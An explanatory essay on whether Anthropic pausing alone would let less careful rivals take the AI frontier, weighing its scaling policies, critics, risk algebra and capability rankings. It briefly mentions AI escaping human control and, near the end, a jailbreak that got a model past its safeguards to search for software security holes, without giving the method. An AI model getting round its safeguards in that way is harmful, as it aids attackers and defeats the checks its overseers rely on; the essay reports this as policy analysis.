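# Are safety-focused AI labs more careful than the rivals who would replace them?

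## The argument and the companies it concerns

A handful of companies train the world's most capable general-purpose AI models. One of them is Anthropic, an American company founded in 2021 by former employees of its rival OpenAI. Anthropic says that reducing the dangers of AI is a main reason it exists. Its leaders warn that AI could help terrorists build weapons or could escape human control. They build it anyway, partly because they expect others to build it regardless, and with less care.

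Anthropic made this argument most formally in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), its policy for managing catastrophic risks, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company wrote that the overall risk of catastrophe depends on all AI developers together. It argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others kept training and releasing models without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. On this reasoning, Anthropic dropped its pledge, repeated in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

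This is the replacement argument: a careful developer should not pause alone, because a less careful one would take its place at the frontier.

### The five premises

Anthropic's paragraph is short and leaves a good deal unstated. In full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Someone else would take the frontier if the careful developer stopped.
2. That successor would be less careful.
3. The careful developer stays careful while it races.
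4. Its presence does not make its rivals faster or more careless by enough to cancel the gain.
5. Ground lost by pausing cannot be won back.

The conclusion is that a unilateral pause, in which one developer halts without any promise from the others, makes the world less safe.

Each premise carries weight. If the successor would be about as careful, a pause changes the name at the top and little else. If the careful developer could catch up again within a few months, it gives up little by stopping. Someone who was 80% sure of each premise, and treated them as independent, would be only about a third sure of all five. (They are surely not independent, and a premise that is slightly wrong does only slight damage, so this is a caution rather than an estimate.)

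Anthropic's February policy discussed the rival that would replace a company that paused, and the ground that company would lose. The passage on this did not discuss whether Anthropic itself would stay careful under pressure, or how its presence affects its rivals. Nine months later, its chief executive took up the effect on rivals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It describes a "race to the top" in which Anthropic adopts a safe practice, recruits and customers favour it for that, and other companies copy the practice to compete. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join Anthropic, and reports that those companies then take much more interest in it. But Amodei concedes a tension, because Anthropic influences rivals most when it leads, and a company in the lead speeds up the whole field.

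The argument is also a forecast. Anthropic described a scenario in which one developer pauses while reckless ones press on, and wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen", though it looked likely enough to prepare for. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps that sentence unchanged. So by Anthropic's own account, there was not yet a case of a careful developer stopping and the world becoming more dangerous as a result.

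Anthropic accepts that the argument has limits. In an appendix to the February policy, it promised to delay development as needed in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead with a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, but cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make that case, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. Both promises fit the argument, because the reason for not pausing disappears when no careless rival is ready to take over. Both also depend on Anthropic's own judgement of where its competitors stand, and the company warned that it would often lack the information to be sure.

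### Basic concepts

A **frontier model** is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of the day. Developers train one by using computers to adjust an enormous set of numbers, the **model weights**, until the model predicts text well and carries out tasks. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Most leading developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards.

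A **safety framework** is a developer's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it promises. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), for example, sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic promises to block dangerous requests with filters, have outsiders try to break those filters, and use security controls to protect the model weights from theft. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, credits Anthropic with the first such framework, in September 2023, and counts 11 other companies that have followed. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks, but each company wrote its own and can change it.

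A **system card** is the report on a model's safety tests that a developer publishes when it releases the model. Since February 2026 Anthropic has also promised a "risk report" every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company offers and some it uses only internally, and has to explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks.

People use **pause** to mean that a developer has stopped training new models, releasing them, or doing the research that leads to them, and a developer can stop any one of these without the others. In November 2026 Anthropic partly paused training and release but continued its research. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported for CNN that the company had halted the general release of new advanced models. It had also delayed its next training run by at least six weeks,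 to January, according to a passage of Amodei's essay that StanislavKrym (2026) reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. OpenAI had paused its own model training earlier in the year. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face had forced the pause, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

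So leading developers do temporarily halt things on their own, but the replacement argument concerns a halt long enough for a rival to take the lead. In the same passage Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, a halt of about three months could be enough for a rival to take the lead.

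Amodei prefers a different word, "pacing". His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), explains that pacing means companies taking enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators confirming it, rather than a halt to training.

### The developers

The table lists the developers as of December 2026 and paraphrases each company's own statement of its purpose. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) roughly means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

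| Developer | Stated purpose | Closed or open models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Build reliable, interpretable and steerable AI; safety research | Closed (Claude) |
| OpenAI (US) | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Mostly closed (GPT); some smaller open-weight models |
| Google DeepMind (UK and US) | Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity | Mostly closed (Gemini); smaller open-weight models (Gemma) |
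| Meta (US) | Bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone | Mixed: open-weight Llama models, but no promise to open its strongest ones |
| xAI (US) | Understand the universe | Mostly closed (Grok); open weights for some older versions |
| Mistral (France) | Put advanced AI in everyone's hands | Mixed, with many open-weight models |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Zhipu (China) | Reach AGI | Mostly open-weight (DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, GLM); Alibaba keeps some of its largest closed |

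These companies can't be ranked by care from the middle column, because a stated purpose is weak evidence of conduct. Anthropic is the only company in the table to mention safety in describing itself. Its entry comes from its *Announcements* page, where it calls itself an AI safety and research company. But OpenAI's founders also gave safety as a main reason for starting that company in 2015, and some of their colleagues later left to found Anthropic.

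The right-hand column matters because a successor that publishes its weights cannot take them back, while a company with closed models can still change its mind later.

### Who uses the argument, and against whom

Anthropic's people use the argument in two forms, and these are easy to run together.

In one form of the argument, the feared successor is a less careful company. The February policy takes this form. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said at the time that stopping training alone while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone", as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark repeated the argument in June in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an article on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones with less and less human work. They wrote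 that more time would probably be a good thing, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. In their view, one company could pause immediately, but this would change the front-runner without starting the public deliberation that is missing.

Favaro and Clark want a joint pause. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. Someone would have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who judges. Checking is the hard part, because a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo and a developer that cheats may gain the lead. Favaro and Clark expect that Anthropic would join such a system if it existed. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation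 of AI*, called the proposal an extremely complex process of arms control, which seems fair.

In the other version of the argument, the feared replacement is an authoritarian state, in practice China. Amodei wrote in November that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing in part that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Amodei also cited AI's benefits and a belief that developers can build it safely, and added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

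The two forms of the argument need different evidence. The form about companies depends entirely on how carefully the successor would handle its models. That hardly matters in the form about states, where the worry about a Chinese developer, even one with excellent safeguards, is what its government would do with the power. According to Amodei's own figures, the nearest rivals of an American frontier developer are also American, so a pause by Anthropic alone would give the lead to one of them first. The fear of authoritarian states is therefore a much better argument against a pause by the whole American industry than against a pause by one company in it.

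### Who rejects it

Some critics deny that rivals would simply carry on. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed that Anthropic stop improving its models for three months, put everything into safety, let outsiders verify this and ask the others to join. It predicted enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow, and little danger that Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers would catch up significantly in so short a time. As evidence, it cited Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model, after which the head of Germany's information security agency called for a national AI safety institute. That shows that one company's sacrifice can move officials, but not that it can move competitors. One commenter thought Anthropic could use a lone pause only once, with a very low chance of setting off a global one.

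Others deny that Anthropic is the careful party. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before the company's stock market debut in November 2026, declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build what it warns about. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led the effort and gathered more than 1,000 signatures within a week, according to its newsletter, *AISN #86* by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026). The signatories disagree about AI development itself. They include the founders of PauseAI, who want it to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for wanting it to go faster. The statement leaves open who would lead in Anthropic's place and whether that would be any better.

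Max Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks. In the institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he calls Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on recursive self-improvement. If that were right, a company that replaced Anthropic would be no worse on the issue that Anthropic itself finds most alarming. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, wants Anthropic to stop that work immediately and push for laws that make its competitors stop too.

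The form of the argument about China also has opponents. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiating hard for an international slowdown. Lifland would resume only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland shares the fear of losing to China but treats it as a reason to negotiate first. This is a plan for a country, though, and it barely affects the case of a single company pausing alone.

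Other critics see little value in either side of the dispute because they doubt the danger or Anthropic's motives for announcing it. In *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), the Internet Governance Project cites its own research against the idea that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful autonomous system. Nolan reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic of seeking regulation to slow its rivals, which the company denies.

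Williams and Freund take a position in between. They think the collective action problem is real, and that it is better for Anthropic to be honest about it than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. They also think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They argue that if competition prevents any company from being careful alone, Anthropic should press for rules that bind everyone. In March 2026, they judged that its efforts to do so fell short of what its own reasoning required.

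## What "more careful" means and how large the difference must be

The replacement argument depends on the successor being less careful than the developer it replaces. The successor could be less careful in policy (it promises less), in conduct (it does less) or in outcome (its work leads to more harm). A developer can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Promises, conduct and outcomes

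Policy is the easiest of the three to study because companies publish it, but how much a policy commits a company to do depends on the wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise to stop development if a model reaches its "critical" risk threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. This sounds stronger than Anthropic's present policy, in which the company promises delay in only two situations, but a model reaches the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the threats on the developer's list. Read literally, the promise no longer applies once a rival has released a model that can do the same damage. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for GovAI, attribute this approach to Meta and add that it is unclear how Meta applies it.

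Conduct is what a developer actually does, whether or not it promised to. Anthropic weakened its policy in February 2026 by dropping its pledge to pause, but Williams and Freund found that it had not lowered any of its existing protections. The change affected future protections. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals did less. Now it starts from a lower level and raises it if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Someone who read only the policies would have concluded that Anthropic had become less careful that month, even though its filters and security controls showed no change.

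In April Anthropic reported meeting two goals from its safety roadmap, a public list of its plans. It had launched some ambitious research projects and finished an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. This is evidence of what Anthropic does, although it comes from the company itself, and launching a research project does not yet protect anyone.

Outcome is what happens to the public, which depends on much besides the developer's efforts. Williams and colleagues note that accidents, such as a model giving harmful health advice, probably increase with the number of users. A careful company with hundreds of millions of users could therefore cause more of this harm than a careless company with few. This makes harm per user a better measure of care than total harm, which better reflects what the public suffers.

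Catastrophes are too rare for a developer's track record to show much about its risk of causing one. A developer with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would still have about an 80% chance of causing none in ten years.

Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, an outside party reviews about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. The policy limits this review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a company could pass it every year and still release a dangerous model.

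The replacement argument is about outcomes, and policy and conduct matter as evidence about them. Conduct is usually better evidence than policy, because a company can rewrite a promise before it has to give anything up to keep it.

### What care is not

People often mistake other qualities, such as openness, for care. Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies' models, but it may then release the model anyway. Williams and Freund doubt that such an admission would provoke the reaction that breaking a pledge to pause would have. So a developer can be candid and still take large risks, while a secretive one may be safer than it looks, since companies keep some protections quiet for security or competitive reasons. Openness is still valuable, because outsiders can't check anything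 without it.

Good intentions are not enough either. Anthropic's old policy required very costly protections, or even a pause, when a model crossed one of the higher capability thresholds. As Williams and Freund explain, this gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. The policy rewarded underestimating the danger, even though the people who wrote it sincerely wanted to be careful.

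Developers can also differ in technical skill. Two developers could spend the same amount on blocking requests for help with weapons, and one could end up with a much better filter. Holden Karnofsky argued in a 2025 80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, that a developer that makes the right choices can get very large safety benefits at very small cost. (Karnofsky works at Anthropic and has a large financial stake in it because his wife co-founded it.) If he is right, a skilled team that cares moderately about safety could build a safer model than a less skilled team that cares more.

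### More careful and careful enough

A developer can be more careful than all its rivals and still not be careful enough. Specialists distinguish absolute risk, which is the total amount, from marginal risk, which is the difference from some baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI models, the models of 2023, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use different baselines, and warns that absolute risk could rise across the industry without anyone detecting it.

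Anthropic's old pledge held its models to an absolute standard, whatever other developers did. The February 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* lets the company take rivals into account. The blogger thezvi described the change more critically in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saying that Anthropic no longer commits to withholding a potentially unsafe model if someone else released one first.

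OpenAI's April 2025 framework also refers to rivals. According to Williams and colleagues, it allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must stay more protective than the other developer. That last condition is a weak guarantee, because it only requires OpenAI to be more careful than one careless company.

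Other industries rarely reason like this. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. European transport regulation does compare new systems with existing ones, but it requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) considered what would happen if companies' risk estimates took account of the extra risk they expected from competitors. Each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

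The practice still rests on a sensible idea. If a terrorist can already get help from a lax company's model, a strict filter on an equally capable model elsewhere may prevent very little. Williams and colleagues accept this logic but point out that it holds only if the harm does not grow with the number of people using risky models, and if the models are no more dangerous in combination than they are separately. The first condition fails for accidents. If a model encourages a distressed user to self-harm, the harm is no less serious because a competitor's model would have done the same.

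This reasoning also weakens the replacement argument as it applies to misuse. If a strict filter achieves little while a lax rival sells an equally capable model, a careful leader protects the public from terrorists mainly during the months when its model can do things no rival's model can.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. The public discovered these figures the week Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused frontier companies of "gambling with our lives". Someone who believes such odds can consistently think that Anthropic is the most careful developer and that no developer is careful enough.

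The replacement argument requires only that Anthropic be more careful than the rivals who would replace it, so it can show that stopping unilaterally would be worse, but not that Anthropic's work is acceptably safe. Anthropic's policy partly accounts for this limit. If the company judges that the industry-wide risk is high and relies on a comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, it must publish the comparison and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve the risk report.

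### How large the difference must be

Some simple algebra shows how much less careful the successor has to be.

Let r_L be the probability of an AI catastrophe if the present leader continues. Let r_j be the probability if the leader pauses and developer j takes over, before counting any good that the pause does. Let q_j be the chance that j takes over if the leader pauses. The q_j values add up to 1.

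A pause also reduces risk, because it gives safety researchers and governments more time and some rivals may join it. Let t be this reduction in percentage points.

If the leader pauses, the risk is the average of the r_j, weighted by the q_j, minus t. The pause makes the world more dangerous only if the result is higher than r_L. Because the chances add up to 1, this is the same as:

Σ q_j (r_j − r_L) > t

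In words, the average extra risk under the possible successors has to be larger than the risk that the pause removes.

Each r is the risk to the world from all developers when a particular company leads. Rivals keep building models whichever company leads, so much of the risk is common to r_j and r_L, and the two will usually differ less than the companies' own practices do. But r_j also has to include anything the world loses when a careful developer falls behind, such as the safety research that Anthropic says it could no longer do.

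The following numbers are invented. Suppose the risk is 10% if the leader continues, and there are three possible successors.

| Successor | Chance of taking over | Risk if it leads | Extra risk | Chance × extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 11% | 1 point | 0.6 points |
| B | 0.3 | 12% | 2 points | 0.6 points |
| C | 0.1 | 20% | 10 points | 1.0 point |

The average risk under a successor is 12.2%, compared with 10% under the leader. If the pause removes 4 points, the successors' average risk falls to 8.2%. The leader should then pause, even though all three successors are more dangerous than the leader and one is twice as dangerous.

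If C is certain to take over, the gap is 10 points, and the same pause raises the risk from 10% to 16%.

The likely successor therefore matters more than the worst rival. Anyone who defends Anthropic by pointing to the most reckless company in the industry also has to say how likely that company is to take the lead. Unlikely successors can still matter. C has only a one in ten chance of taking over, but it accounts for nearly half of the gap. If A stays twice as likely as B to take over, the pause starts to raise the risk once C's chance passes about 31%.

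The result is just as sensitive to t. If the pause removed only 1 point, it would raise the risk even at the original odds. Karnofsky in effect argues that t is small. He imagined a more drastic step than a pause by Anthropic, in which everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies altogether. He expected progress to slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would like AI to progress more slowly, other things being equal, but thought the net effect would be bad. He also expected rivals to welcome Anthropic's withdrawal as a better chance to win, rather than follow its example. His argument compares the two sides of the inequality but gives no numbers for either. How much a pause by one company would delay progress is an empirical question.

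The leader also has to estimate its own risk, and small errors matter. If the leader's true figure in the example is 12% rather than 10%, the gap shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.2. The leader has an obvious motive to underestimate its risk, and even an honest company would find it difficult to compare itself with rivals. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections without having established whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Williams and colleagues use this case to show how hard it is for a company to assess its own model. Assessing a competitor's model is harder still, since the competitor may exaggerate the model's abilities and keep some safeguards secret.

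These risks can also change with a company's circumstances. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is mainly about rivalry between nations, argues that the risk of losing control of AI rises when development is very fast and less cautious. If the same is true of companies, a successor with a comfortable lead might be safer than its present behaviour suggests, and a careful leader might be more dangerous if a rival is close behind.

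### If alignment is very easy or very hard

Some critics think the gap is close to zero however differently the companies behave. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. If alignment is easy, any leader will manage it, since even a reckless company does not want to lose control of its own AI. If it is extremely hard, even the most careful company will fail. On this view, it makes little difference who leads, so a pause that removes any risk at all is worthwhile.

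Greater care could matter if making AI safe is difficult but achievable. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios along these lines. In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are largely sufficient, and the company accepts that its own actions matter much less. In the pessimistic scenario, safety is essentially unsolvable, and Anthropic's role is to gather evidence of this and warn others. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. A developer could then change the outcome by finding safe ways to train powerful models and spreading them.

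This reply is right, but it makes the average gap smaller. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance of being in the middle range and that care makes no difference outside it. The successors would then have to be 5.5 points worse than the leader within that range to produce the example's average gap of 2.2 points. Karnofsky also thinks there is roughly an even chance that things go well even if humanity stays reckless. If so, perfect care by every developer could remove at most about 50 points of risk, and a single leader's care would account for only part of that.

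The objection is weaker than it looks if alignment is easy. A model that does what people ask can also do what a terrorist asks, so filters and security still matter. Anthropic lists intentional misuse among the main risks of its optimistic scenario. Easy work can also take time, and a leading lab with a competitor close behind might skip a few months of straightforward testing, especially if its managers don't believe in the danger, as Karnofsky says of some people in the industry.

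The objection is stronger at the hard end, where by assumption nobody succeeds, but developers could still differ in whether they notice that they are failing and whether they stop. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. It concludes that developers should act as though they may be in a pessimistic scenario until they have enough evidence that they are not. It suggests that in a nearly pessimistic scenario, the right course could be a collective effort to halt AI progress while safety research continues.

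This is a problem for the replacement argument. If alignment is extremely hard, a careful leader's main advantage is that it might recognise this and stop, yet under the argument it should not stop alone. Anthropic's July policy leaves some room to stop, since the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations other than the two in which it has promised to, but this statement of intent is much weaker than a promise.

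If alignment is very easy, there is little risk for a pause to remove, so t is small, as is the gap, and this possibility hardly counts for or against pausing. If alignment is extremely hard, extra time may be almost the only thing that helps, provided that governments use it to agree on a longer halt. That possibility therefore counts in favour of pausing.

The reply also has a difficulty in the middle range, where Anthropic hopes that other companies will adopt its safety methods. The more they do, the safer they become as successors, and the less there is to lose if Anthropic pauses. Methods that sacrifice little revenue or time are the most likely to spread. A lasting gap would have to come mostly from measures that sacrifice more and that rivals are therefore reluctant to copy, such as holding back a profitable model or spending months on security while a competitor catches up.

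## Which developer would take the lead

If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI would probably take the lead, with Google DeepMind close behind. That makes the first premise of the replacement argument the easiest to defend. By most measures Anthropic had the strongest public model in early December 2026, but it led by only a few months and did not lead on some tests.

### Who leads now

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored a record 174, according to that month's issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The five-point gap is unlikely to be noise, since Epoch was 99% sure that Astra was better than a model three points below it.

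Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, five points are worth about four months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Google's best score that month was 166, for Gemini 4 Argon, which is about seven months behind Fable 5.2.

Both figures are probably too long, because OpenAI and Google have since released other models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra followed about a week after Fable 5.2. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts these two at the top of the ECI. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) also ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a separate index, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon about two points behind Astra.

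The top model differs across other tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and cybersecurity, but found it bad at software engineering. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models.

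The disagreement over which developer leads is partly due to which subject is tested. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's previous model beat Anthropic's in mathematics but lost to it in software engineering. Anthropic's strength in software engineering may matter more than it appears to, because writing software is a large part of building the next AI model.

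The evaluation group METR uses a different measure, the "time horizon", which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model completes about half the time. It no longer separates the best models well. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A rival could be twice or half as good without the measure showing it. The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

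All these rankings cover models that outsiders can test. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, also ranks Fable 5.2 first, but warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to selected organisations. Outsiders trying to work out who would take over therefore have to guess about the most relevant models.

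### Weeks, six months and two years

Which developer would take the lead depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. The table assumes that Anthropic stays at 174 while each rival improves at the speed of the frontier. The last column doubles that speed, for a reason explained below.

| Rival | Latest ECI score or lag | Time to catch up at the trend since 2024 | At twice that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
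| OpenAI | 169 (GPT-6 Astra) | About 4 months | About 2 months |
| Google DeepMind | 166 (Gemini 4 Argon) | About 7 months | About 3½ months |
| Best Chinese developer | 7 months behind on average | About 7 months | About 3½ months |

The Chinese figure comes from Epoch AI, which found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023. Every model to lead the index in that time was American.

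A pause of a few weeks would be hard to distinguish from ordinary competition. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year, but Epoch AI found that the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. A company that loses first place for six weeks can regain it with its next release, as Anthropic did in November.

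After six months, the frontier would have moved by about 7 points at the old speed. OpenAI would have passed Anthropic and taken the lead, and Google would be about level with Anthropic or ahead of it. The best Chinese model would be roughly where Anthropic stopped, but its developer would still be months behind OpenAI.

That speed may also be out of date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. If rivals have sped up as much, a developer that pauses loses twice as much ground each month. If they have not, they would need longer to catch up. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the removals were aimed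 at information that could accelerate other developers. So Anthropic evidently thinks it knows things its rivals don't, but outsiders can't judge how large that advantage is.

These gaps also limit what one developer could achieve by pausing alone. If OpenAI is two to four months behind Anthropic, a pause by Anthropic would delay the most capable models by two to four months at most, unless OpenAI also slowed down.

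### Chips, money and people

Over two years, current scores matter less than the resources to train new models. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If this continued, about five-sixths of the world's capacity at the end of a two-year pause would be less than two years old. The developer that bought and used the new chips best would take the lead.

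The distribution of computing capacity favours American companies. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Among the American companies, Google has an unusual advantage because it designs its own chips, called TPUs. The manufacturer, Broadcom, doubled its TPU shipments, measured by computing capacity, between its second and third fiscal quarters of 2026. Google also supplies TPUs to other companies, so it doesn't get all of the added capacity. It can also fund research from its advertising profits, while OpenAI depends more on investors. In the summer OpenAI was considering delaying its stock market listing to 2027 and hoped for a valuation above $1 trillion, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

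Google seems to have trouble keeping its researchers. The same newsletter reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost stock market value after prominent researchers announced they were leaving for OpenAI and Anthropic. A long pause could reverse that flow, because researchers who wanted to go on building stronger models would have good reason to leave Anthropic. Whichever company hired them would gain some of the know-how that Anthropic keeps from METR's readers. It's hard to say whether those who cared most about safety would stay or take their habits to the successor.

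xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is harder to place. In March it came second in a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers, as Stanford HAI (2026) reported, with 1,495 points to Anthropic's 1,503 and OpenAI's 1,481. But the whole spread between those companies was tiny. On this scale, a lead of 22 points means that people prefer the leader's answer about 53% of the time. By autumn, xAI was not among the companies at the top of the ECI or the Artificial Analysis index.

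xAI has also sold computing capacity to Anthropic. A company that expected to take the lead soon would probably keep its chips for its own models, so the sale suggests that xAI had more capacity than it could put to good use, or needed the money more. That counts against xAI as an immediate successor. Over a longer period it counts the other way. If Anthropic paused and no longer needed the capacity, xAI could use it for its own training or sell it to OpenAI, and in either case Anthropic's pause would have freed chips for a competitor.

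### Losing customers and losing the frontier

A rival can take Anthropic's customers without coming close to its position at the frontier. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged in August that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that had brought Anthropic to more than $65 billion in annualised revenue. Fireworks, which runs open models for other businesses, was processing 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's developer service had handled at the end of March.

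Price matters a great deal for this kind of work. On Artificial Analysis's index, OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol equalled GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Mowshowitz thinks Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Anthropic's own Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but is worth having for very hard, complex or long tasks.

If Anthropic stopped training but kept selling its existing models, many customers might not notice for some months. Customers with the hardest problems would leave first, and they would go to OpenAI. Those with ordinary work would leave later, if at all, and many would choose whatever was cheapest.

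Losing customers and losing the technical lead matter for different dangers. Everyday accidents happen where the users are, so they would depend on the cheap models customers moved to. The danger of a new weapon or of losing control comes mainly from the most capable models, so it depends on who trains them. The two losses are connected in the long run, because customers pay for the chips. A company that paused for two years and lost most of its revenue might be unable to catch up.

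### The suspension of Fable 5

The closest thing to an experiment took place in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic's best models off the market. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the government barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using it or Mythos, its version without safeguards. Anthropic could not tell citizens from others, so it suspended access for everyone. The government reportedly acted because Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards, that let Fable search for security holes in software. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and gave no more help than other public models did. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic built a system to detect and block such attempts, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

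Rivals kept working in the meantime. The Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June, according to Epoch AI's data. On 26 June OpenAI announced the GPT-5.6 series, including its most capable model so far. Both companies must have planned these releases well before the order, so the releases don't show that either decided to exploit Anthropic's absence, only that neither visibly slowed its schedule.

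OpenAI could not take full advantage, though, because the government asked it to delay a wide release too, reportedly over similar worries about hacking. OpenAI complied, offering GPT-5.6 only to a "small group of trusted partners", but said that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. For several days, the two leading American developers were both holding back their newest models because of the government.

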